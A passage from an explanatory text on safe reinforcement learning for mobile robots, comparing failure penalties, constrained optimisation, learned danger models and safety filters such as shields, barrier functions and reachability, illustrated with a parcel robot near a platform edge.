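The proof also doesn't cover randomness. If the robot can slip on a wet tile, there may be no state near the edge from which it is certain to avoid a fall. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to hold if some region remains safe against every disturbance. If no such region exists, they expect penalising failure to make the policy worse at its task.

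The proof treats the values of safe and doomed states as separate, but a neural network stores them in shared parameters, so a huge negative value just beyond the edge can distort the estimates for safe positions nearby. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough for a neural network policy. They also warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, so choosing the largest possible penalty is a bad idea for a robot that learns with a network.

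Once the penalty exceeds the threshold, raising it further does not change the optimal policy inside the viability kernel. A cautious designer can therefore set it higher than necessary without making that policy worse at the task. But the penalty also does not create a safety buffer. If driving fast towards the edge and braking at the last possible moment saves time, a robot following the optimal policy will do so whether the penalty is 100 or 100,000.

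### No fixed penalty gives a chosen risk

Many tasks can't be done with zero risk, so a designer may want to allow a small one. Massiani and colleagues show with a tiny example that a fixed penalty is the wrong tool for this. A robot can wait in a safe state for no reward, or take a gamble that earns 1 point and ends in failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01, which means that the robot may gamble with a probability $\theta$ of at most 10%. Under a penalty $p$, its return is

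$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1p)$$

The best policy is to gamble every time if $p$ is below 10 and never to gamble if $p$ is above 10. At exactly 10, the return is zero whatever $\theta$ is, so training may settle on any probability from 0 to 100%, and no penalty makes 10% the uniquely best one.

A simulated robot showed a similarly abrupt switch. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a four-legged robot, the "ant", for running in a wide circle, but penalised it for leaving a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant ran for reward and accumulated huge penalties, but with a weight of 5, it minimised the penalties and never learned to earn any reward.

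Poor exploration is a likely reason for the second result. An untrained robot runs into penalties long before it is skilled enough to earn a reward. If the penalties dominate, it learns to avoid the movements it needs to practise. A parcel robot that loses 1,000 points for each fall might learn to sit still before it has delivered its first parcel, and it would then have no way to learn what a delivery earns.

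Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that no formula gives the penalty needed for a desired level of safety before training, so the designer has to guess a value, train the robot and check the result. A fixed penalty that produces good behaviour by the end of training may still allow too much danger during it.

### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

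Constrained reinforcement learning reverses the designer's job. The designer states how much danger is acceptable, and the algorithm looks for the penalty that achieves it. Each step now has a reward and a separate safety cost, such as 1 for every step in an unsafe state. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected discounted sum of the costs, and $d$ is the limit.

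*Lagrangian* methods do this with an adjustable penalty $\nu$ per unit of cost. After each round of training, they compare the measured cost with the limit:

$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \nu_k + \beta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\right)$$

If the limit is 10, the measured cost is 30 and $\beta$ is 0.01, the penalty rises by 0.2. When the cost drops below the limit, the penalty shrinks. Like a thermostat, the method corrects a problem only after measuring it, in this case a cost above the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns that the policy may break the limit while the penalty is still adapting, and that engineers should not confuse such a method with a hard safety filter.

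Achiam and colleagues found that a Lagrangian method kept the ant's cost roughly within the limit until about the 350th round, when the ant learned to run. The cost then rose faster than the method could increase the penalty. On a simpler task, in which the robot was a moving point, they also tried a very high starting penalty of 1,000. This kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward.

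Their own method, *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), recalculates the penalty at every update. It collects experience with the current policy and estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. Then it picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates are reliable only for small changes. Before accepting the change, CPO checks it against the estimates and shrinks it if necessary. If the policy is too far over the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a step that only reduces the cost.

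Accounts of CPO differ on how much this guarantees. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes it as making sure that each policy update is safe. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) is more exact, and credits CPO with limiting how large the worst violation at each update can be. The bound that Achiam and colleagues prove is

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

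where $\delta$ is the largest allowed change in the policy per update, and $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's next action changes the expected future cost. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is 1,400 times $\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ is only 0.01, the cost may exceed the limit by 14, which could be more than the limit itself. For a robot that plans far ahead, the formal guarantee is therefore close to empty, and the case for CPO rests on experiments.

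In those experiments, Achiam and colleagues had simulated robots run in circles or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost near the limit in every task, more steadily than the Lagrangian method did. To leave a margin for CPO's approximations, they usually also added a term to the cost for the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state. Two years later, Ray and colleagues compared the methods on Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks whose layouts change at random in every episode. CPO did poorly there compared with the Lagrangian methods. Achiam co-wrote both papers, so a rival's bias can't explain the reversal, and the simpler Lagrangian method looks like the better starting point.

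Ray and colleagues also argue that engineers could reuse a cost kept separate from the reward, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building or carrying. They address the objection that a designer can get the cost function wrong just as easily as the reward. They accept that cost functions need care, but reply that methods for learning a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost. They recommend comparing methods by their average cost over the whole of training, which counts every accident the robot has while learning.

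The limit applies to an average, so a robot that falls once in a hundred deliveries satisfies a limit of 0.01 falls per delivery, even if it lands on someone when it falls. If riskier behaviour earns more reward, optimisation also tends to use up the allowance. In the simpler tasks of Achiam and colleagues, CPO drove the cost almost exactly to the limit. Only a limit of zero rules out contact altogether, and in that case, by the threshold theorem, a large enough fixed penalty already has the right optimum.

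### Penalties for coming close

A penalty for failure does not teach the robot to keep its distance, so a designer who wants a buffer can also penalise it for entering a zone around a hazard. The robot then loses points well before any contact, which makes learning easier, and the designer controls the size of the zone. It is hard to choose how large the penalty should be for each moment in the zone. Rough arithmetic for the parcel robot in a crowd, with illustrative numbers, shows how narrow the range of workable penalties is.

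Suppose the robot loses $c$ points for every decision it makes within 1.09 m of a passenger. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery ten seconds away is worth about 37 points now. If the robot starts by passing half a metre from a standing passenger, it stays within 1.09 m for about two seconds and loses roughly $18c$ points. A detour that takes one second longer reduces the delivery's present value by about 3.5 points. The robot therefore learns to take the detour only if $c$ is above about 0.19.

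If the platform is so crowded that somebody is within 1.09 m for the whole trip, the penalties total about $63c$. When $c$ is above about 0.58, the best policy is to stay parked in an empty corner, which loses 1 point in total. This threshold is much lower for a delivery twenty seconds away.

| Time to delivery | Robot takes the detour if $c$ is above | Robot stays parked in a crowd if $c$ is above |
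|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 20 s | 0.07 | 0.16 |

No single value of $c$ works for both trips, because any value high enough to make the robot go round a lone passenger on the short trip will keep it from ever setting out on the long one when the platform is full. Discounting causes this, since it shrinks the reward for a distant delivery far more than the penalties for the next few seconds.

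A fixed-width zone also penalises a robot that has correctly stopped to let a group walk past at half a metre, even though it needs only 0.36 m at a standstill. The robot may then learn to back away from people, perhaps towards the edge. It would be better to penalise the robot only when it is closer than the buffer for its current speed.

### Distance from randomness

Sarsa's detour came from random moves during training. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study how to get the same effect on purpose. They use *entropy regularisation*, a standard technique that rewards a policy for keeping its choices spread out. Entropy measures this spread. It is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for a policy that picks evenly among four actions and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for one that picks evenly among three. Training then maximises

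$$\text{expected return} + \alpha \times \text{expected discounted entropy}$$

where $\alpha$, the *temperature*, sets how much the spread is worth.

The test grid is a smaller cliff walk with a fence that blocks every move into the cliff. In a cell beside the fence, the robot has only three of its four actions, so the entropy of its choice is at most 1.10, compared with 1.39 in the open. Each step beside the cliff therefore reduces its entropy bonus by up to $0.29\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. Cells one row further out are also worth slightly less, because some moves from them lead to cells beside the fence, and the effect spreads outward in the same way. Higher temperatures produced longer routes, further from the cliff.

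A real platform has no fence, so Massiani and colleagues replace it with a failure penalty. A higher temperature makes the robot act more randomly, including moving over the edge, so at a high enough temperature any fixed penalty becomes too small. They partly solve this by deploying only the policy's most likely action in each state. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, this version never fails if each action always has the same result in a given state.

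Massiani and colleagues also trained a simulated pendulum that starts upright. Its reward rose as its lean approached 40°, an angle its motor is too weak to hold, and it lost 90 points if it fell past 90°. At higher temperatures it learned to lean less and survived stronger disturbances to its actions than any in training. A simulated one-legged hopper, with a penalty of 500 for losing its posture, also became more robust and hopped more slowly. In some runs at high temperature it stood still instead of hopping and collected the reward for staying upright. They call this "arguably the most robust behaviour", which is true, but a parcel robot that stood still would not deliver its parcels.

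Many engineers lower the temperature towards the end of training to get a sharper policy. Massiani and colleagues advise against this where robustness matters. The cliff walk supports their advice, since Sarsa's path moves back to the edge as the random moves become rarer.

Of the methods so far, this one comes closest to producing a policy that keeps away from danger by itself, even after the designers have removed the randomness. But the distance it keeps depends on how many safe actions remain, not on the 0.30 m that the parcel robot's brakes and map require. The tests, all in simulation, cover disturbed actions but not a wrong map or a passenger who changes direction.

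### Collisions that training does not remove

Even a well-chosen penalty works only if training gets close to the optimal policy. Andersson and Doherty (2019), in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, tested this on a deliberately easy problem. A simulated robot had to stay near the centre of a 3 m square while up to three round obstacles, each 1 m across, moved at random. The robot could reach 2 m/s, twice the speed of the obstacles, and could change direction instantly because it had no inertia. At each step it lost points for its distance from the centre, plus 500 times its degree of overlap with any obstacle, so leaving the centre was always better than a serious collision.

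The robot learned with PPO, a popular algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. After 5 million decisions, the learning curve looked flat and training seemed finished. After 40 million, which is 46 days of driving at ten decisions a second, the robot still had a hard collision every five to ten minutes. Runs of up to 120 million decisions with more cautious settings helped only a little. Networks that had learned by imitating a good controller had already handled harder versions of the task safely, so the task was not the obstacle.

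Andersson and Doherty found two likely causes. One is that PPO explores by adding noise to the robot's actions, but the noise has to fade for the robot to steer precisely between obstacles. When they reduced the noise in a simpler test with random disturbances, learning slowed severely. The other is that a robot can get stuck on a bad route that is better than every small variation of it. When they started a robot close to such a route, training settled on it in four runs out of five.

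The researchers also made the collision penalty proportional to the overlap, so a light touch brought only a small penalty and could be the robot's best choice. They suggest adding a 5 cm margin for real use. Based on the calculations for the walking passenger, that margin would be far too small around people, but it would at least remove the reward for brushing past them.

### Forgetting the fall

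A robot that has learned to avoid falls may later forget the penalty and fall again. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in a deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Once the policy avoids the edge, new experience contains no falls. Training keeps adjusting the network to fit that experience, and the estimates for the edge drift because almost nothing in the data corrects them. Eventually the network overestimates the value of going over the edge, and the robot has to fall again to correct the estimate. Q-learning with a table does not have this problem, because an entry stays the same until the robot visits that state again.

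The problem appears even in a simple game. A player stands on a slope and can step left or right, but sometimes slips at random. Higher positions earn more reward, but the player falls off if she goes too far. The DQN quickly learned to turn back near the top. As training continued, it switched back and forth between that policy and one that always walked right, and the rate of falls never dropped to zero. A variant based on Sarsa did not fix the problem.

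Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network, the danger model, which estimates the probability $d(s)$ that state $s$ will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the *fear radius*. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the states just before it join a permanent list of dangerous examples, and earlier states join a list of safe ones. The danger model trains on equal numbers of examples from each list, so examples from old falls stay in its training data. The DQN then loses $\lambda\,d(s)$ points for moving into state $s$, where $\lambda$ scales the penalty. In effect, this is a learned proximity penalty that measures closeness in steps instead of metres.

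On the slope, with a fear radius of 5 steps, every network with a danger model permanently stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. In Cart-Pole, where a cart must balance a pole, a plain DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, while the best runs with intrinsic fear failed only a few hundred times. Lipton and colleagues found that other runs did badly because the danger model gave a warning only in the last five steps, when the pole was already past saving. A penalty in these doomed states is of little use to a robot that needs to know when to turn back. Widening the radius to 20 steps gave earlier and more gradual warnings, but the researchers had to phase the fear in slowly because every attempt was at first shorter than 20 steps, so everything looked dangerous.

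The method needs a detector, such as an impact sensor, that recognises each catastrophe. Even its best Cart-Pole runs needed a few hundred catastrophes to learn from, so a robot that works among passengers could be trained this way only in simulation.

Intrinsic fear also did not always make the player safer. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which a diver shoots fish and must surface for air, networks with a danger model lost lives at about the same rate as those without one but scored clearly higher. They seemed to lose fewer lives early in training, and later to play in a way that earned more points but led to more deaths.

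## How does an overriding controller decide when to step in?

An overriding controller can protect a robot starting with its first decision, whereas a penalty protects the robot only after it has learned from the penalty. To do this, the controller must be able to identify, before the robot acts, any action from which the robot could not recover.

### Monitor, fallback and rule

Researchers in several fields developed overrides separately and gave them different names, but *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows that these overrides share three parts. The *monitor* checks whether a proposed action is safe. The *fallback* is a manoeuvre that would keep the robot safe from then on. The *intervention rule* determines what the robot does when an action fails the check. In a simple override for the parcel robot, the monitor compares the distance to the edge with the stopping distance,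 the fallback is full braking, and the rule is to brake whenever the check fails.

The monitor defined by Hsu and colleagues allows an action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe forever after the robot has carried it out. It looks ahead in this way because failure can become unavoidable before anything has gone wrong. The fallback must remain available, even if the robot never needs it.

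*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect override by two conditions. Every executed action keeps the robot inside the largest safe set, and every proposed action that already does so passes unchanged. On the platform, this override would let the robot drive toward the edge at full speed and brake at the last possible moment. According to Hsu and colleagues, nobody can compute such an override for most practical robots, so most monitors sometimes stop a robot that was in no danger.

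### Three ways to change an action

Suppose the parcel robot is 0.7 m from the edge, its monitor allows at most 0.5 m/s towards the edge, and the policy selects a higher speed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts overrides by how they handle this.

*Masking* removes the dangerous actions before the policy chooses. If the robot can pick 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 m/s, the mask leaves only the three lowest speeds. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write the masked policy as

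$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,S(s,a')}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and $S(s,a)$ is 1 for a safe action and 0 for a dangerous one. If the policy originally gave the five speeds probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15%, the three that remain now have about 17, 33 and 50%. If no action is safe, a default action takes over.

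*Replacement* lets the policy output any action and swaps a dangerous one for a safe action that need not resemble it. Suppose the policy outputs a velocity of 0.8 m/s towards the edge and 0.6 m/s along it. If the fallback is braking, the robot brakes in both directions, although its movement along the edge was harmless. Some versions pick a random safe action instead. Thumm and Althoff's override for robot arms also uses replacement.

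*Projection* executes the safe action nearest to the proposed one. It solves

$$\min_{\tilde a}\; \lVert \tilde a - a \rVert \quad \text{subject to } \tilde a \text{ being safe in state } s$$

where $a$ is the proposed action and $\tilde a$ the executed one. The parcel robot slows to 0.5 m/s towards the edge and keeps its 0.6 m/s along it.

Replacement with a fallback takes the least computation of the three, because the override needs only one safe action. A mask must check every action at every decision. For a robot that chooses among ten speeds and ten headings every tenth of a second, that is a hundred checks each time.

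Masking is harder still when the robot can choose any speed in a range. Krasowski and colleagues proposed a method that scales the whole range down to a smaller, safe one, but both ranges must have the same centre. If the parcel robot can normally drive at up to 1 m/s towards the edge or away from it, a limit of 0.5 m/s towards the edge also limits it to 0.5 m/s away from the edge. The method halves every proposed speed, so 0.8 m/s becomes 0.4 m/s. This keeps the robot safe but makes it back away from the edge more slowly than it needs to.

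### Which rule works best?

Krasowski and colleagues searched 620 papers and found 47 with methods that guarantee safety during both learning and use. They then compared the three rules in two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane despite small random disturbances. They tested five learning algorithms, repeated each configuration ten times, and gave all three rules the same safe set. In the main comparison, the replacement rule used randomly chosen safe actions.

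Robots with an override never left their safe set, while those without one broke the safety limits during training, even after their learning had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection. On the pendulum, the rules hardly differed by the end of training. Nearly every combination of rule and algorithm averaged between −0.06 and −0.15 in test runs, where 0 is a perfect score, and the two clear exceptions both used projection.

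Projection performed worse partly because the nearest safe action usually lies on the safety boundary. After a few consecutive corrections, the robot has hardly any safe actions left. Small rounding errors also sometimes made the optimisation problem unsolvable, so the override still needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point some way inside the boundary instead. They also cite Fisac and colleagues' argument that, in an uncertain world, a robot is better off taking the action that moves it furthest from danger than making the smallest correction.

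These results are a good reason to try replacement first, and it is also the easiest rule to build, but they are weak evidence for how it would perform on a crowded platform. Both tasks involved staying near a balance point, with no edge to follow and no people to avoid. The intervention rates for masking are also not comparable with the others. For replacement and projection, the researchers counted the steps on which the override changed the action. A mask never changes an action, so for masking they measured how much it reduced the set of available actions.

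### Shields built from a written rule

All three rules depend on a monitor that distinguishes safe actions from dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds such a monitor, called a *shield*, from a rule written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must hold now, at the next step or always. Temporal-logic rules can also cover sequences of events. For example, a designer could require the parcel robot to stand still for three seconds after any contact with a passenger, which a map of dangerous positions cannot express.

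The shield also needs an *abstraction*, a simplified model of everything the surroundings might do. An algorithm then treats safety as a game between the robot and its surroundings, in which each action the robot takes leads to the worst outcome the model allows. It works backwards from failure to find every state from which the robot can always avoid it.

A small model of the parcel robot illustrates this. Its floor is divided into cells a thirtieth of a metre long, and at 1 m/s the robot crosses three cells per decision. In the model, each decision to brake lowers the robot's speed by one cell per decision, but the lower speed applies only from the next decision.

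The algorithm first marks every state from which the next move goes over the edge. At 1 m/s, these are the states with fewer than three cells left. Then it marks every state in which all available actions lead to a marked state. With four cells left at 1 m/s, even a braking robot will have only one cell left at the next decision, while still moving at two cells per decision, so the algorithm marks that state too. It repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark, which leaves these requirements:

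| Speed (m/s) | Cells the shield requires | Distance (m) | True braking distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1.00 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The shield requires more room than the robot needs because its model delays the effect of the brakes. The model's simplifications must overestimate the room needed. If the model had applied each lower speed immediately, the shield would have required only 0.10 m at 1 m/s, and the robot would have gone over the edge.

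During operation, the shield just looks up which actions are allowed. At 0.67 m/s with five cells left, the robot may hold its speed or slow down, but not speed up. With three cells left, it may only slow down. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks only actions that could lead to an unavoidable failure somewhere in the abstraction.

One example is a hot-water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. Opening the valve adds up to 2 litres a second, and after each switch the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore stops the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow could fill the tank. The algorithm derived the 93-litre limit, which was not written into the rule, by looking ahead in a game with 602 states.

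Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that can go before the policy, where it masks unsafe actions, or after it, where it replaces them. When the shield comes after the policy, the policy can also output a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to build a shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, so the method suits small, coarse models. A grid fine enough to represent a whole platform, with the positions and speeds of twenty passengers, would have far too many states.

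### Barrier functions and gradual slowing

A *control barrier function* avoids the grid. It is a formula $h$ that gives a number for every state, positive or zero inside the safe set and negative outside. The override lets $h$ fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In its simplest form, the condition is

$$\dot h \ge -k\,h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $k$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

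For the parcel robot near an edge, let $d$ be the distance to the edge and $m$ a margin that the robot must keep. A natural choice is $h = d - m$. If the robot moves towards the edge at speed $v$, the distance shrinks at that speed, so $\dot h = -v$. The condition becomes $-v \ge -k(d-m)$, or

$$v \le k(d - m)$$

With $k = 1$ per second and $m = 0.2$ m, the robot may approach at 1 m/s when it is 1.2 m away, at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.7 m away, and not at all at 0.2 m. This is where the 0.5 m/s limit in the earlier example comes from. An override that brakes at the last moment for the same 0.2 m mark would allow much higher speeds:

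| Distance to the edge (m) | Barrier limit (m/s) | Highest speed from which full braking stops the robot at 0.2 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.6 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that is 1.2 m from the edge, moving at 1 m/s, and brakes at the last moment reaches the mark in 1.15 seconds, braking fully for the last 0.3 seconds. Under the barrier, it slows continuously. It is 0.57 m from the edge after one second and 0.25 m after three, and in theory it never reaches the mark. Passengers and parcels get a smoother ride, but every delivery close to the edge takes longer.

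The constant $k$ controls this trade-off, and the robot's hardware limits how large it can be. A robot that follows the barrier limit exactly must decelerate at $kv$. At 1 m/s with $k = 1$, that is 1 m/s², less than a third of what the brakes can deliver. With $k = 3.3$, the robot could hold 1 m/s until it was 0.5 m from the edge, but it would then need the brakes' full 3.3 m/s². With $k = 20$, it could still be moving at 1 m/s when it was 0.25 m from the edge. It needs all of that distance to react and stop, so it would have no margin left for errors in the map.

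The interval between decisions also limits $k$. In one 0.1 s interval at the permitted speed, the robot covers a fraction $0.1k$ of the distance left to the mark. If $k$ is above 10 per second, the robot could pass the mark before the next decision, and Hsu and colleagues' proof for barrier functions excludes such values.

A robot's motors need time to change its speed, but all of this assumes that the speed follows the command immediately. Engineers often start from such a simplified model. The tutorial *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) explains how to build barrier functions for complicated robots, including legged and flying ones, from those for much simpler models.

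Barrier functions are usually used with projection. For many robots, finding the nearest action that satisfies the condition is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The hard part is finding a valid $h$. A straight edge makes this easy, but Hsu and colleagues say existing methods for constructing $h$ tend to work only for restricted classes of robot and scale badly to complex robots among many moving agents.

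### Reachability: computing the largest safe set

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set directly. Like a shield, it treats safety as a game against the worst case, but it works with real distances and speeds instead of a short list of situations. Hsu and colleagues trace the idea to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games in the 1950s and 60s. Isaacs showed that the yes-or-no question of whether a pursuer catches an evader can be recast as a question of how close the pursuer gets.

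For the parcel robot, the evader is the robot and the pursuer is everything outside its control, such as a slippery floor. The *safety value* $V$ of a state is the closest the robot will come to the edge if it acts as well as possible while conditions are as bad as possible. On dry tiles at 1 m/s, the robot needs 0.15 m to brake, so $V$ is 0.25 m when it is 0.4 m from the edge. At 0.1 m, $V$ is −0.05 m, which means the robot is doomed to go over the edge. If a wet patch might halve the grip at any moment, braking can take 0.30 m, and $V$ at 0.4 m drops to 0.10 m. At 0.25 m, the robot is safe on dry tiles, but $V$ is −0.05 m if the floor may be wet.

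The computation runs backwards in time. It starts with $V = g$, where $g(x)$ is the robot's distance to the edge in state $x$, and repeats the step

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_u \min_d V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}$$

until the values stop changing. Here $u$ is the robot's action, $d$ is the disturbance (not the distance, as it was for the barrier), and $f$ gives the next state. The inner minimum picks the worst disturbance, and the maximum then picks the robot's best action against it. The outer minimum keeps a record of the closest approach, so a robot cannot make up for a fall by returning to a good position later.

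Once the values are computed, the override checks the value of the state that the proposed action would lead to under the worst disturbance. If that value is zero or more, it allows the action. Otherwise, it executes the action with the highest value. Oh and colleagues call this permissive override perfect, as long as the computation is exact.

The override can also make the ride unpleasant. If the policy keeps pushing towards the edge, the override brakes until the state is safe, the policy speeds up, and the override brakes again. Engineers call this *chattering*. One remedy is to use $V$ itself as a barrier function, which Hsu and colleagues show is possible where $V$ is smooth. The robot then slows gradually and can still use all of the largest safe set. *Safety with Agency* (2025) uses both techniques in an override that corrects a human racing driver as little as possible.

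The computation quickly becomes unmanageable as variables are added. With a grid of 100 values for each variable, a robot described by position and speed along one line needs 10,000 grid points. Adding position and speed along a second direction, plus a heading, brings this to ten billion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, while Krasowski and colleagues put it at four. The parcel robot has at least four (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), and each passenger adds four more.

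Even with a faster computer, an overriding controller cannot always guarantee that the robot and a person never touch. If the controller treats a passenger as a pursuer who can walk at 1.6 m/s, and the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, the passenger can always catch the robot on open ground. If every contact counts as failure, the safe set is then empty and the controller rejects every action. Designers therefore have to weaken the requirement, often to passive motion safety.

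### Predictive filters: always keep a plan to stop

At each decision, a *predictive filter* simulates what would happen if the robot carried out the proposed action once and then switched to the fallback. The action passes if the simulated robot avoids failure and ends in a state it can safely stay in, such as standing still on the platform. This method needs no large calculation in advance.

Suppose the parcel robot is 0.42 m from the edge and moving toward it at 1 m/s, and the policy keeps proposing to drive on. The filter requires the robot to be able to stop at least 0.05 m short of the edge, to allow for errors in the map.

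| Distance now (m) | Distance after driving on for 0.1 s (m) | Distance after then braking to a stop (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.17 | pass |
| 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.07 | pass |
| 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.03 | brake now |

When the filter rejects the third action, the robot follows the plan that the filter checked one decision earlier, which is to brake from 0.22 m and stop 0.07 m from the edge. Each action that passes gives the robot a new verified plan, and if an action fails, the robot follows the previous plan. The filter lets the robot continue at 1 m/s only if it is at least 0.30 m from the edge, the buffer calculated earlier.

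A better fallback gives the policy more freedom. If the only fallback is braking in a straight line, the filter will stop a robot that could easily have turned away. Hsu and colleagues point out that with the best possible fallback and the largest safe set as its target, a predictive filter becomes the same permissive override that reachability produces. More advanced versions optimise a new fallback at every decision, keeping its first action as close as possible to the policy's proposal. A fallback can also come from a neural network, as long as the simulation still checks it.

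*A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework for Nonlinear Systems* describes the choice between computing safe sets in advance, which scales badly to complex robots, and solving the problem during operation, which takes a lot of computing. For the parcel robot and a mapped edge, a predictive filter with a braking fallback seems the best starting point. It needs no grid or specially devised formula, and an engineer can check its arithmetic by hand.

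### What the guarantees assume

Hsu and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all these methods. If the monitor accepts the fallback in the robot's starting state, the robot never fails, whatever the policy does, even if the policy is untrained or completely random. This guarantee is much stronger than any penalty can give, but every part of it depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

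The model must be accurate or err only on the cautious side. If the tiles are wet but the filter in the table is still set for dry brakes, it starts braking 0.22 m from the edge. The robot now needs 0.30 m to stop, so it goes over at about 0.5 m/s. A robust filter is designed for the weakest brakes the engineers expect. It would have started braking from 1 m/s at 0.45 m, which is 15 cm earlier than the wet tiles require. The barrier with $k = 1$ would have kept the robot on the platform without any change, because it never requires more than 1 m/s² of braking at this speed and wet brakes still provide 1.7 m/s².

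A shield's guarantee no longer holds when the real world behaves in a way that its model excludes. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, such an event counts as a win for the robot, because the shield only has to work in a world that fits its model. Krasowski and colleagues recommend *conformance checking*, which tests whether the model covers all the behaviour that engineers have recorded from the real machine. This test can catch errors in the model only if the recordings include the conditions that expose them, such as a wet day.

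Disturbances also need a known limit. If the parcel robot slips towards the edge at up to 0.1 m/s on sloping tiles, the barrier that ignores this lets it drift past the 0.2 m mark. The speed limit then turns negative, which means that the robot must back away, and the drift stops 0.1 m from the edge. With a slip of 0.3 m/s the robot would go over. The robust condition subtracts the largest expected slip $w$ from the permitted speed:

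$$v \le k(d-m) - w$$

For a slip of 0.1 m/s, the speed limit at 0.7 m falls from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s, and the robot must stop 0.3 m from the edge instead of 0.2 m.

Sometimes nobody can set a firm limit on how hard a passenger might bump or shove the robot. Designers can then use a *probabilistic* guarantee, which allows failure with a small chosen probability. Hsu and colleagues consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but warn against it where the stakes are high, because the rare events it leaves out may be the ones that matter most. The stakes are high for a robot among passengers beside a railway track.

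The robot must also start inside the safe set, and Oh and colleagues make this a condition of their proof. If someone switches the override on when failure is already unavoidable, no action passes the monitor's check and braking does not help. The same happens if a passenger pushes the robot to a position that the monitor would never have allowed. Starting every run at rest on clear floor takes no extra effort.

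An override cannot protect a robot from a hazard its sensors miss. Krasowski and colleagues therefore insist that engineers also verify the perception system, so that its errors stay within known bounds.

Hsu and colleagues describe a predictive filter for places the robot has not yet seen, which counts only confirmed free space as safe. The filter allows an action only if the robot can then stop within the area its sensors have already cleared. Their proof covers only static surroundings, so it applies to an unmapped edge but not to a person who walks into the cleared area.

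Moving hazards also make safe stopping places less reliable, because a spot that is safe now may be in the path of a luggage trolley ten seconds later. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the usual guarantee for an optimising predictive filter when the safe end states change over time.

An overriding controller must decide in time to act. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 10 cm if the calculation takes 0.1 s too long. If an optimising filter finds no solution, it should follow the last plan it verified. Hsu and colleagues also caution that the robot must remain safe between decisions.

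Robust versions of an override handle most of these problems by keeping more distance, and the distances add up. A parcel robot that allows for wet brakes, an extra 10 cm of position error and one missed calculation needs 0.65 m at 1 m/s, more than twice the original 0.30 m. Near people, the worst case grows faster, and eventually the robot finds no acceptable action and stands still. Hsu and colleagues call this the freezing robot problem. They recall that early self-driving prototypes sometimes failed to merge into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

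A safety guarantee covers only certain failures under certain conditions, which engineers write down as the *operational design domain*. Hsu and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection, sometimes raised by critics, that such a guarantee is impossible. For the parcel robot, the conditions might include a top speed of 1 m/s, a mapped edge and tiles that are at worst wet. They don't include ice, so the operator should leave the robot in its charging bay on frosty mornings.

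## How are robots kept from drops and falls when no exact model exists?

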